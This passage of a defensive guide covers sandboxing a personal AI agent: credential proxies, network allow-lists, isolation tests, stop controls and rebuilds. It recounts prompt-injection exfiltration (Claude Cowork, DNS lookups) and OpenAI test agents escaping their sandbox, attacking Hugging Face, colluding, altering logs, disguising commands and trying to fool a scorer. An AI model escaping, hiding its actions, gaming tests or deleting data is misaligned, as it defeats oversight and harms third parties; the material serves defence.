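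Software can enforce part of this rule. Anthropic says its sandbox runtime blocks writes by default to Git hooks and several agent settings at the top level of a project. On Linux, though, it decides which files to block when the session starts, so it doesn't cover a Git project that the agent creates during the session.

The designer has no build scripts, but a spreadsheet can contain macros, which are small programs that run inside it. She can ask for the results as a CSV file, a plain-text table that can't hold macros. Programs in a Docker sandbox can also put text on the host's clipboard, although they can't read what is already there. After a session she should check what she is about to paste, particularly into a terminal.

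Shared skills can spread harmful instructions from one sandbox to another. If she lets one sandbox write to Docker's shared skills folder, an agent there can change instructions that an agent in another sandbox loads later. Docker says this puts all the sandboxes sharing the folder inside one trust boundary, which would undo the separation between her two sessions.

### Accounts and tokens

A leaked login can expose everything in an account, not just a single document such as an invoice. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), one of several recent papers to criticize the credentials agents usually get, describes them as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets" and proposes a safer way for agents to log in. The description means that any program running alongside the agent can use the credentials, anyone can copy them elsewhere, they give more access than the task needs, and the service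 accepts them from whoever presents them.

These tokens also tend to be left in settings files. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found 12 keys in a file of terminal settings. The audit also found an OpenClaw settings file that every user of the machine could read. Programs inherit other credentials through environment variables, which are settings a program passes to the programs it starts. Anthropic says that commands in Claude Code's built-in sandbox inherit these variables by default, and offers a setting that removes credentials for Anthropic and cloud providers. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* goes further and starts the agent through a small program that first removes variables that look like credentials.

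If the agent has its own account on each service, the owner can close that account without changing her own password, and she can more easily see which actions were the agent's. But the agent's account should have fewer rights than hers. If the agent is a second administrator of her accounting service, an attacker who steers it can do anything there that she could.

Tokens can grant less access than accounts. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker, a program between agents and their tools that issues a new token for each part of a task. Each token covers only that part, expires soon and works only for the program that received it, so a thief who copies it to another computer can't use it. An attacker who has taken over the agent can still use the token, but only for that part of the task.

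A short token lifetime mostly helps against theft, because it leaves a thief less time to use the token. An attacker who already controls the agent may need only seconds. At PocketOS the agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so an hourly expiry would hardly have mattered. A token valid only for the system the agent was working on could have prevented the deletion. When a service allows it, designers should therefore first limit what a token can do and then set the earliest practical expiry.

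### A credential proxy, request by request

A credential proxy keeps the token out of the sandbox altogether. Muse's credential store, described earlier, is one version of the idea. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how another works, and for the designer's connection to her model it goes like this:

1. She stores her model key on the laptop, outside the sandbox. On a Mac or Windows computer, Docker puts it in the system's protected store for passwords.
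2. Inside the sandbox, a meaningless placeholder takes the key's place.
3. The agent prepares a request to the model, with the placeholder where the key should be, and sends it. The request has to pass through the proxy on the laptop.
4. The proxy checks that the network rules allow the destination, and whether the destination belongs to the service for which she stored the key.
5. If it does, the proxy writes the real key into the request's header, the part that identifies the sender, and forwards the request.
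6. The model's reply comes back through the proxy to the agent.

If an injected instruction tells the agent to send its key to a stranger, the stranger gets the placeholder.

Some defaults are looser than the designer needs. Docker makes a stored key available to all her sandboxes unless she ties it to one. The proxy can also fetch the key from a password manager as needed, but then keeps it for 55 minutes unless she changes the setting. If she replaces a stolen key in the password manager, the old one may stay in use until that time runs out, so she should also cancel it with the service.

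The real credential can still end up inside the sandbox. Docker warns that, with some third-party agents, logging in from within the sandbox stores the real token there. Setting a key by hand as an environment variable inside the sandbox also puts the real key there.

A web connection is normally encrypted all the way from the program to the website, so a proxy in between can't read a request or add a key to it. Anthropic describes two solutions. The proxy can decrypt each request, change it and encrypt it again, which works only if the programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. Or a tool outside the sandbox can make the request, so that the agent only asks the tool for, say, a list of unpaid invoices and receives the list.

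Credentials for websites with an ordinary login page are harder to keep out of the sandbox. An experimental Docker feature can replace a placeholder anywhere in a request with the real value, including one that the agent types into a password field. The password stays outside, but the website returns a session cookie, which normally goes into the sandbox's browser and may work until the session ends. For her client's purchasing website, the designer should therefore log the agent out after each session rather than rely on hiding the password.

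### Misuse of the access a proxy grants

A credential proxy stops the agent from copying a key but not from using it. If the key allows its holder to delete invoices, an injected instruction can lead the agent to send a delete request, and the proxy will add the key as usual. The accounting service then receives a properly authenticated request.

A stricter design checks the operation as well as the destination. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a custodian that holds the credentials, checks that the agent has permission for a particular operation and then carries it out itself. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a working example in Claude Code on the web. Git runs inside the sandbox with a limited credential that only Anthropic's proxy accepts. When the agent tries to upload code, the proxy checks details such as whether the upload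 goes to the one branch (line of development) that the session may change. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after these checks pass.

The agent can still upload bad code to that branch, but it can't overwrite the others. The designer isn't going to write a proxy that can interpret requests to her accounting service, but she doesn't need one if the drafts-only login she planned is available.

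### No network, or a short list of destinations

A sandbox with no network connection is the easiest to reason about. Vercel, which rents out sandboxes, offers a mode that blocks all outbound traffic and suggests it for agents that work on private data. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends the same for the sandboxes where company agents run their code. The agents themselves run elsewhere and stay connected to the model.

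The designer's sandbox encloses the whole agent, so it needs one connection. Anthropic describes a way to provide it in which the container has no network, only a local channel to a proxy on the host. The proxy controls what gets forwarded, and a program that doesn't use it has no other way out.

Such a proxy normally works from an allow-list. When a program requests a connection to a named site, the proxy refuses unless the name is on the list. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* explains that the list should contain names rather than numeric addresses because large services change their addresses frequently.

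But the name in a request isn't always where the traffic ends up. The proxy in Anthropic's built-in sandbox relies on the name that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use an allowed name to reach a different site hosted by the same delivery network. Two research systems close some of these gaps:

- The proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a design for testing coding agents, refuses a connection if the program asks for an approved name but then gives a different server name while setting up encryption.
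- *Sandlock* (2026) looks up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps that address for the whole session, so nobody can redirect the name later. It also rules out wildcards, entries that permit every address under a domain.

An allow-list of fixed addresses suits an agent that spends an hour matching invoices better than an assistant that runs for weeks, because a service's address may change during those weeks. *Caging the Agents* mentions keeping up with address changes as one of the practical difficulties of its own allow-lists.

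A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply finer rules. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI models, describes one that checks the site, the page and the type of request. Such a proxy could let an agent download software from a site but not upload anything to it. The proxy gives a reason when it refuses a request, so the agent's tools fail at once instead of waiting for a response.

The same proxy can allow wider access while the sandbox is being prepared, then switch to stricter rules and close every connection opened under the old ones before the agent runs its first command. The designer can do this by hand with Docker. She creates a sandbox with no shared folder, installs the spreadsheet tools the agent will need, removes the permissions for the download sites and only then copies in the invoices. This way, the sandbox never has both her invoices and an open connection to the download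 sites.

When an agent tries to reach a new site, Claude Code's built-in sandbox prompts the user for approval and, if she agrees, adds the site to the allowed list. NVIDIA considers one-time approval inadequate and wants a fresh decision each time the agent needs to go beyond its limits. Yet that means more prompts, and NVIDIA shares Meta's worry that people approve them by reflex. For a fixed monthly job, the designer can avoid the problem by refusing all new destinations, since an agent that is matching invoices has no good reason to contact a site it didn't need last month.

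### Name lookups and the local network

Before connecting to a website by name, a program has to look up the site's numeric address. It sends the name to a server in the domain name system (DNS), which may forward the request to a server belonging to the domain's owner. The request can therefore carry data to that owner, even if the program never connects to the website.

An Amazon cloud product for running code written by AI agents had this gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* covers research that Phantom Labs published in March 2026. The researchers tested the product's "Sandbox" network mode with a CSV file containing hidden instructions. They got whole files out through name lookups, including credentials and financial information, while the product kept reporting that network access was off. Amazon said that lookups were meant to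 work in this mode and changed the documentation instead of the product. That may be reasonable for customers who read the documentation, but most people would assume that nothing can leave a sandbox without network access.

NVIDIA recommends sending DNS lookups only to trusted servers. Those servers also have to reject names that aren't on the allow-list, because otherwise they may forward a lookup to an attacker's server. Docker's *Default security posture* says lookups in its sandboxes go through an internal server that applies the network rules. Vercel's strictest mode blocks lookups completely.

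The sandbox also has to block the home network, because a request to a printer, a backup drive or the router doesn't go over the internet. In May 2026, Docker listed private network addresses and the laptop's own internal address among the destinations its sandboxes block by default. A name on the allow-list could also resolve to one of these addresses, so the proxy in *Who Grades the Agent?* checks for this and refuses the request. The paper's firewall rules also block the proxy from reaching private addresses, in case an attacker takes it over.

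### Why a permitted destination can still be a way out

An allow-list limits which services an agent can contact, but not whose account it uses there. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this problem in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own. PromptArmor's hidden instructions led the agent to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

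The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the attack needed no human approval. It also worked in a test with Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine, and the attack sent the files out through a connection that every such agent needs, without escaping the virtual machine.

*Who Grades the Agent?* narrows this connection with a relay, a small program that handles only requests to the model. The relay adds the owner's key itself and by default forwards only requests for the model to produce text. It therefore blocks the provider's file storage and any tools that run on the provider's servers, such as web search. These server-side tools are easy to overlook because a search that starts at the provider never passes through the owner's proxy.

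Broad lists of allowed domains make the problem worse. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests how coding agents work under security restrictions, uses a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. Programmers need many of these domains because their software comes from many places. Docker's default list includes a wildcard for Google's programming services that covers far more than AI models. Any service where a stranger can open an account and receive data is a possible way out. A proxy that sees only the domain can't distinguish the stranger's account from the owner's.

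A package mirror is a server that keeps copies of software packages and fetches new ones from the internet, so a sandbox that can contact only a mirror is still indirectly connected to the internet. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that an agent that takes over a permitted service can reach everything the service can, which is how OpenAI's agent got out of its sandbox before it broke into Hugging Face. If the designer installs her tools beforehand, the agent doesn't need a mirror while it has her data.

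Some of the destinations a sandbox permits aren't the user's choice. GitLab says its own agent sandbox always permits four, including the customer's GitLab server. The designer should therefore check all the rules in force, not just those she added. Docker has a command that lists the active rules, and Cambridge's guide also recommends checking the log of blocked requests before permitting anything new.

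### The designer's files, accounts and destinations

| Stage | Files | Accounts | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the matching sandbox | None | None | Download sites for the tools she installs |
| Matching invoices | Copies of one month's invoices, and a bank statement without the account number | A model key, held by the proxy | The model's provider |
| Filling in forms | The checked table of dates, invoice numbers and amounts | A model key, held by the proxy; a drafts-only login for the accounting service; the client's website only if software holds each submission for her approval | The model's provider, the accounting service and, where permitted, the client's website |

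She should remove Docker's other default destinations for both sessions. Anthropic says Claude Code also doesn't need two further sign-in domains if she uses a model key instead of a subscription. She should switch off the agent's web search too, because it runs on the provider's servers.

In the matching session, the connection to the model is the remaining leak. Anthropic confirms that the provider receives whatever the agent reads, with or without a sandbox. Removing the account number from the file keeps it from the provider, but her clients' names and the amounts they paid have to stay in because the agent needs them for the matching.

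The same connection could in principle carry her files to someone else's account, as happened with Cowork. Docker's proxy makes that harder because it replaces the key in the header with hers, so an upload that relies on an attacker's key in that header should go to her own account. The proxy still protects less than a relay that refuses all uploads. If a client's invoices are too sensitive for this, she has to leave them out and match them by hand.

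The form-filling agent can contact more places but has much less to reveal. It could put last month's amounts into the wrong field, or into a message to the client if the purchasing website has a message box. It can't leak the bank statement because it has never had it.

### The mailbox problem

None of this works well for an agent connected to a real mailbox, because the agent's login gives it access to every message on the mail provider's server, however well the designer isolates the machine.

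A mailbox also provides the other conditions for a leak. Anyone can send it untrusted content, and Willison gives the example of a friendly email that asks the assistant to forward password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them. If the agent has permission to send mail, it can leak data without any other outbound channel. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) counts one-time passwords sent by email among an agent's credentials. Even if a credential proxy hides every token the designer owns, the agent could still read a new login code in her inbox.

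Network rules are little help, because the mail service has to be on the allow-list. *Caging the Agents* says that its allow-lists would have stopped an agent that was deceived by a false identity from sending sensitive content to its entire mailing list. They would stop an agent from contacting an unfamiliar mail server, but if the agent sent the message through its usual service, the proxy would allow the connection. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents need filters on the recipients they write to as well as the sites they contact, but found that only some agents had even basic network filtering.

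The second mailbox suggested earlier receives only forwarded invoices, and the agent can't send from it. If the mailbox leaks, it exposes only the invoices and messages in it, so the designer can judge the risk and limit it by deleting old mail every month. The forwarding rule has to run in her main mailbox, where the agent can't change it.

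## Testing the isolation, monitoring the agent and rebuilding

After the designer has chosen a sandbox, picked the files to copy into it and limited its outbound traffic to a few destinations, the isolation is still untested, and a wrong setting is easy to miss. OpenAI reports that the security company Irregular meant to test OpenAI's models for hacking skills without internet access, but a configuration mistake let the models reach the public internet.

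Isolation that works at first can also fail later. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. OpenAI later warned in its technical report that gaps often open by accident, through human error or a combination of seemingly unrelated changes. The designer should test the isolation before she first uses the agent, and again after each update to the agent, the sandbox software or the operating system.

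### The test routine

She should run most of the tests from a terminal inside the sandbox, using `cat` to print a file and `curl` to fetch a web address. Asking the agent whether it can read her tax return is a poor test, because the model may refuse or answer without trying. The agent's own file tool may run outside the sandbox, so she should test it separately by telling the agent to open the file with that tool and checking the result.

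Each test that should fail needs to be paired with one that should succeed. If the Wi-Fi is down, no website will be reachable, but that doesn't show that the network rules work.

| Test | Expected result | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Put a text file with a nonsense phrase in the Documents folder, then try to open it from inside the sandbox and with the agent's file tool | An error, either "no such file" or "permission denied" | The sandbox shares more than she intended, or the file tool runs outside it |
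| Open one of the copied invoices | The invoice opens | The workspace isn't connected, so the error in the marker-file test may mean nothing |
| Try to save a file to the Documents folder from inside, then look for it on the laptop | No new file on the laptop, even if the command seemed to work | The sandbox can write to the host |
| Contact the model's provider | Any reply from the provider, even an error message | The connection is broken, so refusals elsewhere prove nothing |
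| Contact a website that isn't on the allow-list, by name and by numeric address | No reply from the site, and an entry in the log of blocked requests | The rules are inactive or cover only some kinds of request |
| Look up the address of a name that isn't on the list | No address | Data could leave through name lookups |
| Contact the router and the printer | No reply from either | The agent can reach the home network |
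| Try to approve a draft with the agent's accounting login | The accounting service refuses | The login has more rights than she intended |
| Use a fake credential from the laptop | An alarm by email | The alarm doesn't work, so later silence would mean nothing |
| Create a file, then restore the snapshot taken before it | The file is gone and the agent starts normally | The snapshot is incomplete or unusable |

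A proxy may answer a blocked request with its own error page, which is easy to mistake for a reply from the site. The log of blocked requests shows whether the proxy blocked the request.

Some network limits, such as proxy settings, work only on programs that follow them. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale from 0 to 4 for the strength of a sandbox's limits, on which a limit that programs can ignore scores only 1. The designer can check for this by repeating the website test with `curl` set to ignore its proxy settings. If the page loads, a malicious script could load it too.

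The fake credential is a key that looks real but opens nothing. Security specialists call it a canary token, and several free services issue them. When anyone tries to use the key, the service emails the designer. She checks that the email arrives, then leaves the key in the workspace in a file with a name like "passwords". The agent at PocketOS found a real token in much the same way and used it. An alarm from the matching sandbox would be especially serious, because that sandbox can't contact the service that issued the key, so the key must have got out. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing was stolen, since a thief could take the invoices and ignore the key.

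The restore test often reveals a misunderstanding about shared folders. A live shared folder is on the laptop, so restoring the sandbox doesn't bring back an invoice that the agent deleted from that folder. For a dedicated machine, the designer should test the restore on the day she sets it up, when a bad backup would make her lose an hour but no work.

None of these tests would reveal an exploitable flaw in the hypervisor, and they cover only the routes the tester thinks of. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through a service OpenAI had just rebuilt failed, but two days later agents were on the internet through the same service.

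### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents left their isolated environment through a service that OpenAI provided for installing software, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

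OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run. |
| July 4 to 6 | The supporting service fails under the agents' activity. Staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of it, and rebuild it. |
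| July 7 | The tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containing them. |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes its role public. |

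The agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the July 19 alert. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The alert of June 27 is the more useful failure to study, because the monitoring tool worked and the staff found the right test run, but they had no rule requiring them to stop after such an alert. Information also failed to reach the right people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but that the wider implications "were not yet understood" when the tests resumed in July.

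At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, obtained credentials for live systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). It said at the time it had found no evidence of changes to its public models, according to Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

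OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on July 25 and later paused its frontier training until October 1. In November, California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

OpenAI also let three people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for answers to the test, but the investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the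 scoring program worked so they could fool it.

OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs, so their report is good evidence about the agents' behaviour but does not show that the repairs work.

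### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines instead of containers. It controls that code's network access at two independent layers, one at the sandbox and one in the wider group of computers, so that a mistake in one doesn't open a path to the internet. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still contact, and it has removed the service involved in the incident from that environment.

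The redesign includes tripwires, which work like the designer's fake credential, and automated programs that continually check whether the controls still hold. It also makes shutdown faster. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In November, OpenAI announced a central stop system called Control Room. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the system cuts a job off from its model within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it, and that it refuses all requests if it fails.

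The evidence for the new monitoring comes from OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the July activity, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test because OpenAI already knew what to look for. An incident in September is more convincing, although it also shows that the isolation had failed again. A configuration mistake let a model in training onto the internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

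When OpenAI set agents to attack its new defences, they found ways out of its virtual machines, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports. OpenAI has fixed those flaws and now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages, without any live internet access. By November 18, it had concluded that isolated environments alone can't contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

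Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". She pointed out that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never sealed, and contrasted it with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect systems from the internet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, also wants stronger containment but thinks people should prepare for the possibility that even the best practices won't be enough.

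Khlaaf is right about the supporting service, and OpenAI's move to offline training is a step towards what she describes. Wildeford's warning also looks justified, since OpenAI's own agents escaped from defences it had just strengthened. Isolation is still useful on either view if people are monitoring the agent, because each barrier gives them more time to respond.

### What ordinary users can learn from the incident

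The designer's agent is in a very different situation from OpenAI's models. OpenAI asked those models to attack software, and gave some of them far more reasoning time than its customers can buy. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

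That is OpenAI's own figure for one test, and the remaining rate isn't zero. Customers can also use one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Still, an agent asked to match invoices is unlikely to look for unknown flaws in a hypervisor.

The role of the supporting service does carry over, and it is another reason to keep the allow-list short.

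Impossible tasks also affect how agents behave. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The designer can give her agent an acceptable way to fail by telling it to list any invoice it can't match. This instruction makes the agent less likely to look for a way around a limit, although it doesn't enforce anything.

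The mistake of June 27 is the easiest to repeat at home. Someone busy with a deadline who sees an odd connection will tend to find a harmless explanation for it, so the designer should decide in advance what to record and which signs will make her stop the agent.

### Records outside the agent's reach

An agent that can change its own log can hide what it did. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of their report that OpenAI's agents altered some logs they could reach. The transcripts that the investigators read didn't come from those logs, and the investigators saw no successful change to the originals, so keeping the originals elsewhere had worked.

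But a record stored in a safe place can still contain false information. In more than 96 transcripts, agents had made it look as though they were running one command while they ran another. All the examples that the investigators saw were small trials and easy to notice. The designer therefore shouldn't rely only on the agent's transcript, which partly repeats what programs inside the sandbox report. She should compare it with records that other systems make:

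- The network proxy's log of permitted and blocked connections, stored on her laptop.
- The sign-in and activity history of each online account that the agent uses.
- The model provider's record of how much the agent's key was used, and when.
- A copy of the agent's saved instructions, skills, scheduled tasks and settings, made just after set-up and stored where the agent can't write.

She doesn't have to read this line by line. For the matching session, the network log should show only one destination, the model's provider. The key should show no use on days when she didn't run the agent. Anything else needs an explanation. If the agent runs all the time, she can compare its current settings with her saved copy once a week and save a new copy after each change she made herself.

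### Signs that call for a stop

Microsoft expects intruders to seek lasting control of the agent more often than they install ordinary malware, so several of the warning signs are small changes to settings. One is a new consent that gives an app access to an account. Many online services let a user grant lasting access by clicking "Allow", and changing the password may not end it.

| Sign | Where the designer can see it | What it may mean |
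|---|---|---|
| A scheduled task she didn't create | The agent's task list and the operating system's scheduler | Someone else's instructions will run without her |
| Changed instructions, or a source that the agent newly trusts | A comparison with her saved copy | A stranger's text has become a standing order |
| A new skill, or a tool that no longer asks for approval | The agent's settings | The agent can do more than she allowed |
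| A new account consent | The security page of each online account | An app has access that may outlast the agent |
| A connection to an unfamiliar place, or a program that accepts connections from outside | The network log and the machine's list of connections | Data is leaving, or somebody can control the machine remotely |
| An alarm from the fake credential | Her email | Someone has read the workspace and tried to use what was in it |

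Some of these have innocent causes, such as an agent update that adds a scheduled task. The designer should still stop the agent before looking for the cause, because a false alarm would only delay a spreadsheet. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes sense for a company with staff on call day and night who can investigate while a job runs, but she has nobody to investigate while she is meeting a client.

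### Who can stop the agent, and how

A stop control has to work even if the model doesn't follow instructions, unlike the orders Summer Yue typed into the chat. OpenAI's Control Room acts when a job requests output from the model, so the job can't continue by ignoring a message.

The designer can do something similar by cancelling the agent's model key. Without the model, the agent can't choose any further steps. A script that it has already started will keep running, though, so she should shut down the environment first:

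- She stops a sandbox on her laptop from the host, with the sandbox software's own stop command. Closing the window may leave it running in the background.
- She takes a dedicated machine off the network by switching off the guest Wi-Fi, and then turns off the power.
- She pauses a hosted agent in the vendor's app, and then removes its access on the security page of each connected account. The second step works even if the app doesn't respond.

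A thief who has already copied a token can still use it after she switches off the machine, so with every kind of agent she should secure the accounts next.

Whoever receives an alert also needs the authority to act on it. OpenAI's on-call responders can now end an experiment themselves. In a small company, anyone who notices a sign on the list should be free to stop the agent without asking its owner. If the designer's assistant runs while she is on holiday, she should leave somebody at home a short written list of the steps for stopping it, including which plug to pull.

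She can also test whether her usual way of stopping the agent works. She has the agent start a script that writes the time to a file every second, then stops the agent and checks that no new times appear in the file.

### Why a compromise survives a restart

A restart stops running programs but doesn't erase what the agent has stored. Planted notes, like those in the IMDA's example, re-enter the model's context at the start of each session. Skills also reload, along with any code they contain. Saved settings still control which tasks start automatically and which tools need no approval.

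Erasing the whole machine removes all of these, but not account consents or stolen tokens, because those work through online services.

This happened during OpenAI's incident on July 19. Agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found secret keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access without a second break-in.

### The rebuild routine

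Besides regular reinstallation, Microsoft advises companies to write a plan in advance that covers isolating the agent, replacing its credentials, reviewing account consents and examining its workspace. For the designer's old laptop, such a plan could look like this:

1. Disconnect the machine. If she wants to find out what happened, she copies the workspace and the logs to an external drive and opens nothing from it on her own laptop.
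2. From her own laptop, cancel the agent's model key, change the passwords of its accounts, sign out all their open sessions and remove every consent she doesn't recognise.
3. Erase the old laptop and restore the first snapshot, which she took before the agent logged in anywhere. Then install all updates, because an old snapshot brings back old flaws.
4. Restore only the state that is safe.
5. Create new credentials for the agent and enter them on the clean machine. If she had entered them before erasing it, the intruder could have copied them too.
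6. Run the whole test routine again before giving the agent any real work.

Step 4 needs the most judgement. A backup of OpenClaw's workspace leaves out credentials but contains the agent's working state, which may include a planted note, so a recent backup is not necessarily clean. The designer often won't know when the trouble started. At OpenAI, for example, agents had found forbidden ways onto the internet more than a month before the alert of June 27.

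| Saved state | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Original invoices and bank statements | Copy them again from her own laptop |
| Finished tables | Restore them as plain text after checking them against the originals |
| The agent's notes | Keep only lines that she has read and understands, or start with none |
| Instructions and settings | Enter them again from the copy she saved at set-up |
| Skills | Reinstall only those she still needs and trusts |
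| Scheduled tasks | Create them again by hand |
| Tokens, cookies and backups of the full settings folder | Do not restore them |

Microsoft says that backing up the full folder makes restoring easier, but warns against using the backup when someone may have stolen the credentials inside. After a suspected compromise, the designer has to assume that the credentials may have been stolen.

She should replace credentials whenever one of the signs appears, even if she later finds a harmless cause, unless she can rule out that anyone read them. She should also replace them when a vendor announces a leak or she finds a real key in the sandbox. Microsoft also recommends replacing them regularly but doesn't give an interval. A credential proxy reduces this work, because a key that never entered the sandbox can't have leaked from it. The proxy doesn't protect the login for her client's purchasing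 website once the agent has used it, so she should change that password after any suspicious session.

A rebuild closes only the route the owner knows about. OpenAI blocked one route in early July, restarted its tests and lost control again within about a day. If the designer can't work out how an intruder got in, she should give the rebuilt agent less access than it had before, for example by exporting the invoice emails herself for a month instead of reconnecting the second mailbox.

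The invoice-matching sandbox needs hardly any of this, because she deletes it after each session and starts the next one from fresh copies. An instruction planted in one session can't persist into the next unless she carries it over in a file.

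## What isolation does to the agent's usefulness

The designer's invoice-matching agent has a folder of copied files and a few installed tools, and it can connect only to its model. These limits protect the designer, but they also change what the agent can do for her in three ways.

Isolation makes some tasks impossible. If a supplier's invoice is missing from the folder, the agent can't search the user's mailbox for it or download it from the supplier's website, so it can only report that the invoice is missing.

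Other tasks take more steps. Suppose a supplier sends invoices in an old spreadsheet format that the installed tools can't open. With an open internet connection, the agent could download a converter in seconds. Inside the sandbox, it may write its own, which takes longer and can go wrong. Or the designer may have to convert the file herself and start again.

But some tasks become easier, because the agent can work without asking. If it ran directly on her laptop, she would want to approve each script before it started. In the microVM it can run forty scripts while she is at a client's office, since they can damage only copies of her files.

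### Fewer approval prompts

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced approval prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. A large drop was almost certain, because Claude Code had previously asked before most commands, and the sandbox lets commands run without a prompt as long as they stay within its limits.

Anthropic didn't say how many people or sessions it counted, or what they were working on. It also didn't report how many tasks the agents finished, how much time people saved or how often something went wrong. The saving probably varies a lot with the work. An agent that edits files in one folder rarely reaches the sandbox's limits, while one that visits many websites has to keep asking for access to new ones.

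The comparison behind the 84% is also out of date for many users. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People who keep this default see few prompts with or without a sandbox.

Unlike auto mode, a sandbox sets limits that don't depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of the reviewing model let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The same article calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since the user has to configure each new ability. But the designer's monthly job hardly changes, so she would rarely need to adjust her sandbox after setting it up.

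### How carefully people read approval prompts

Removing permission prompts is a loss only if people were reading them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

An experiment in the same article is stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task, and partway through each session the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

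Anthropic published these results to justify auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a command. But this was equally true at the start of a session, so it doesn't easily explain why they became less careful as they saw more prompts.

Surveys by university researchers have found similar results. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some choosing more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the share who read carefully is probably lower.

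Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents. More warnings are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

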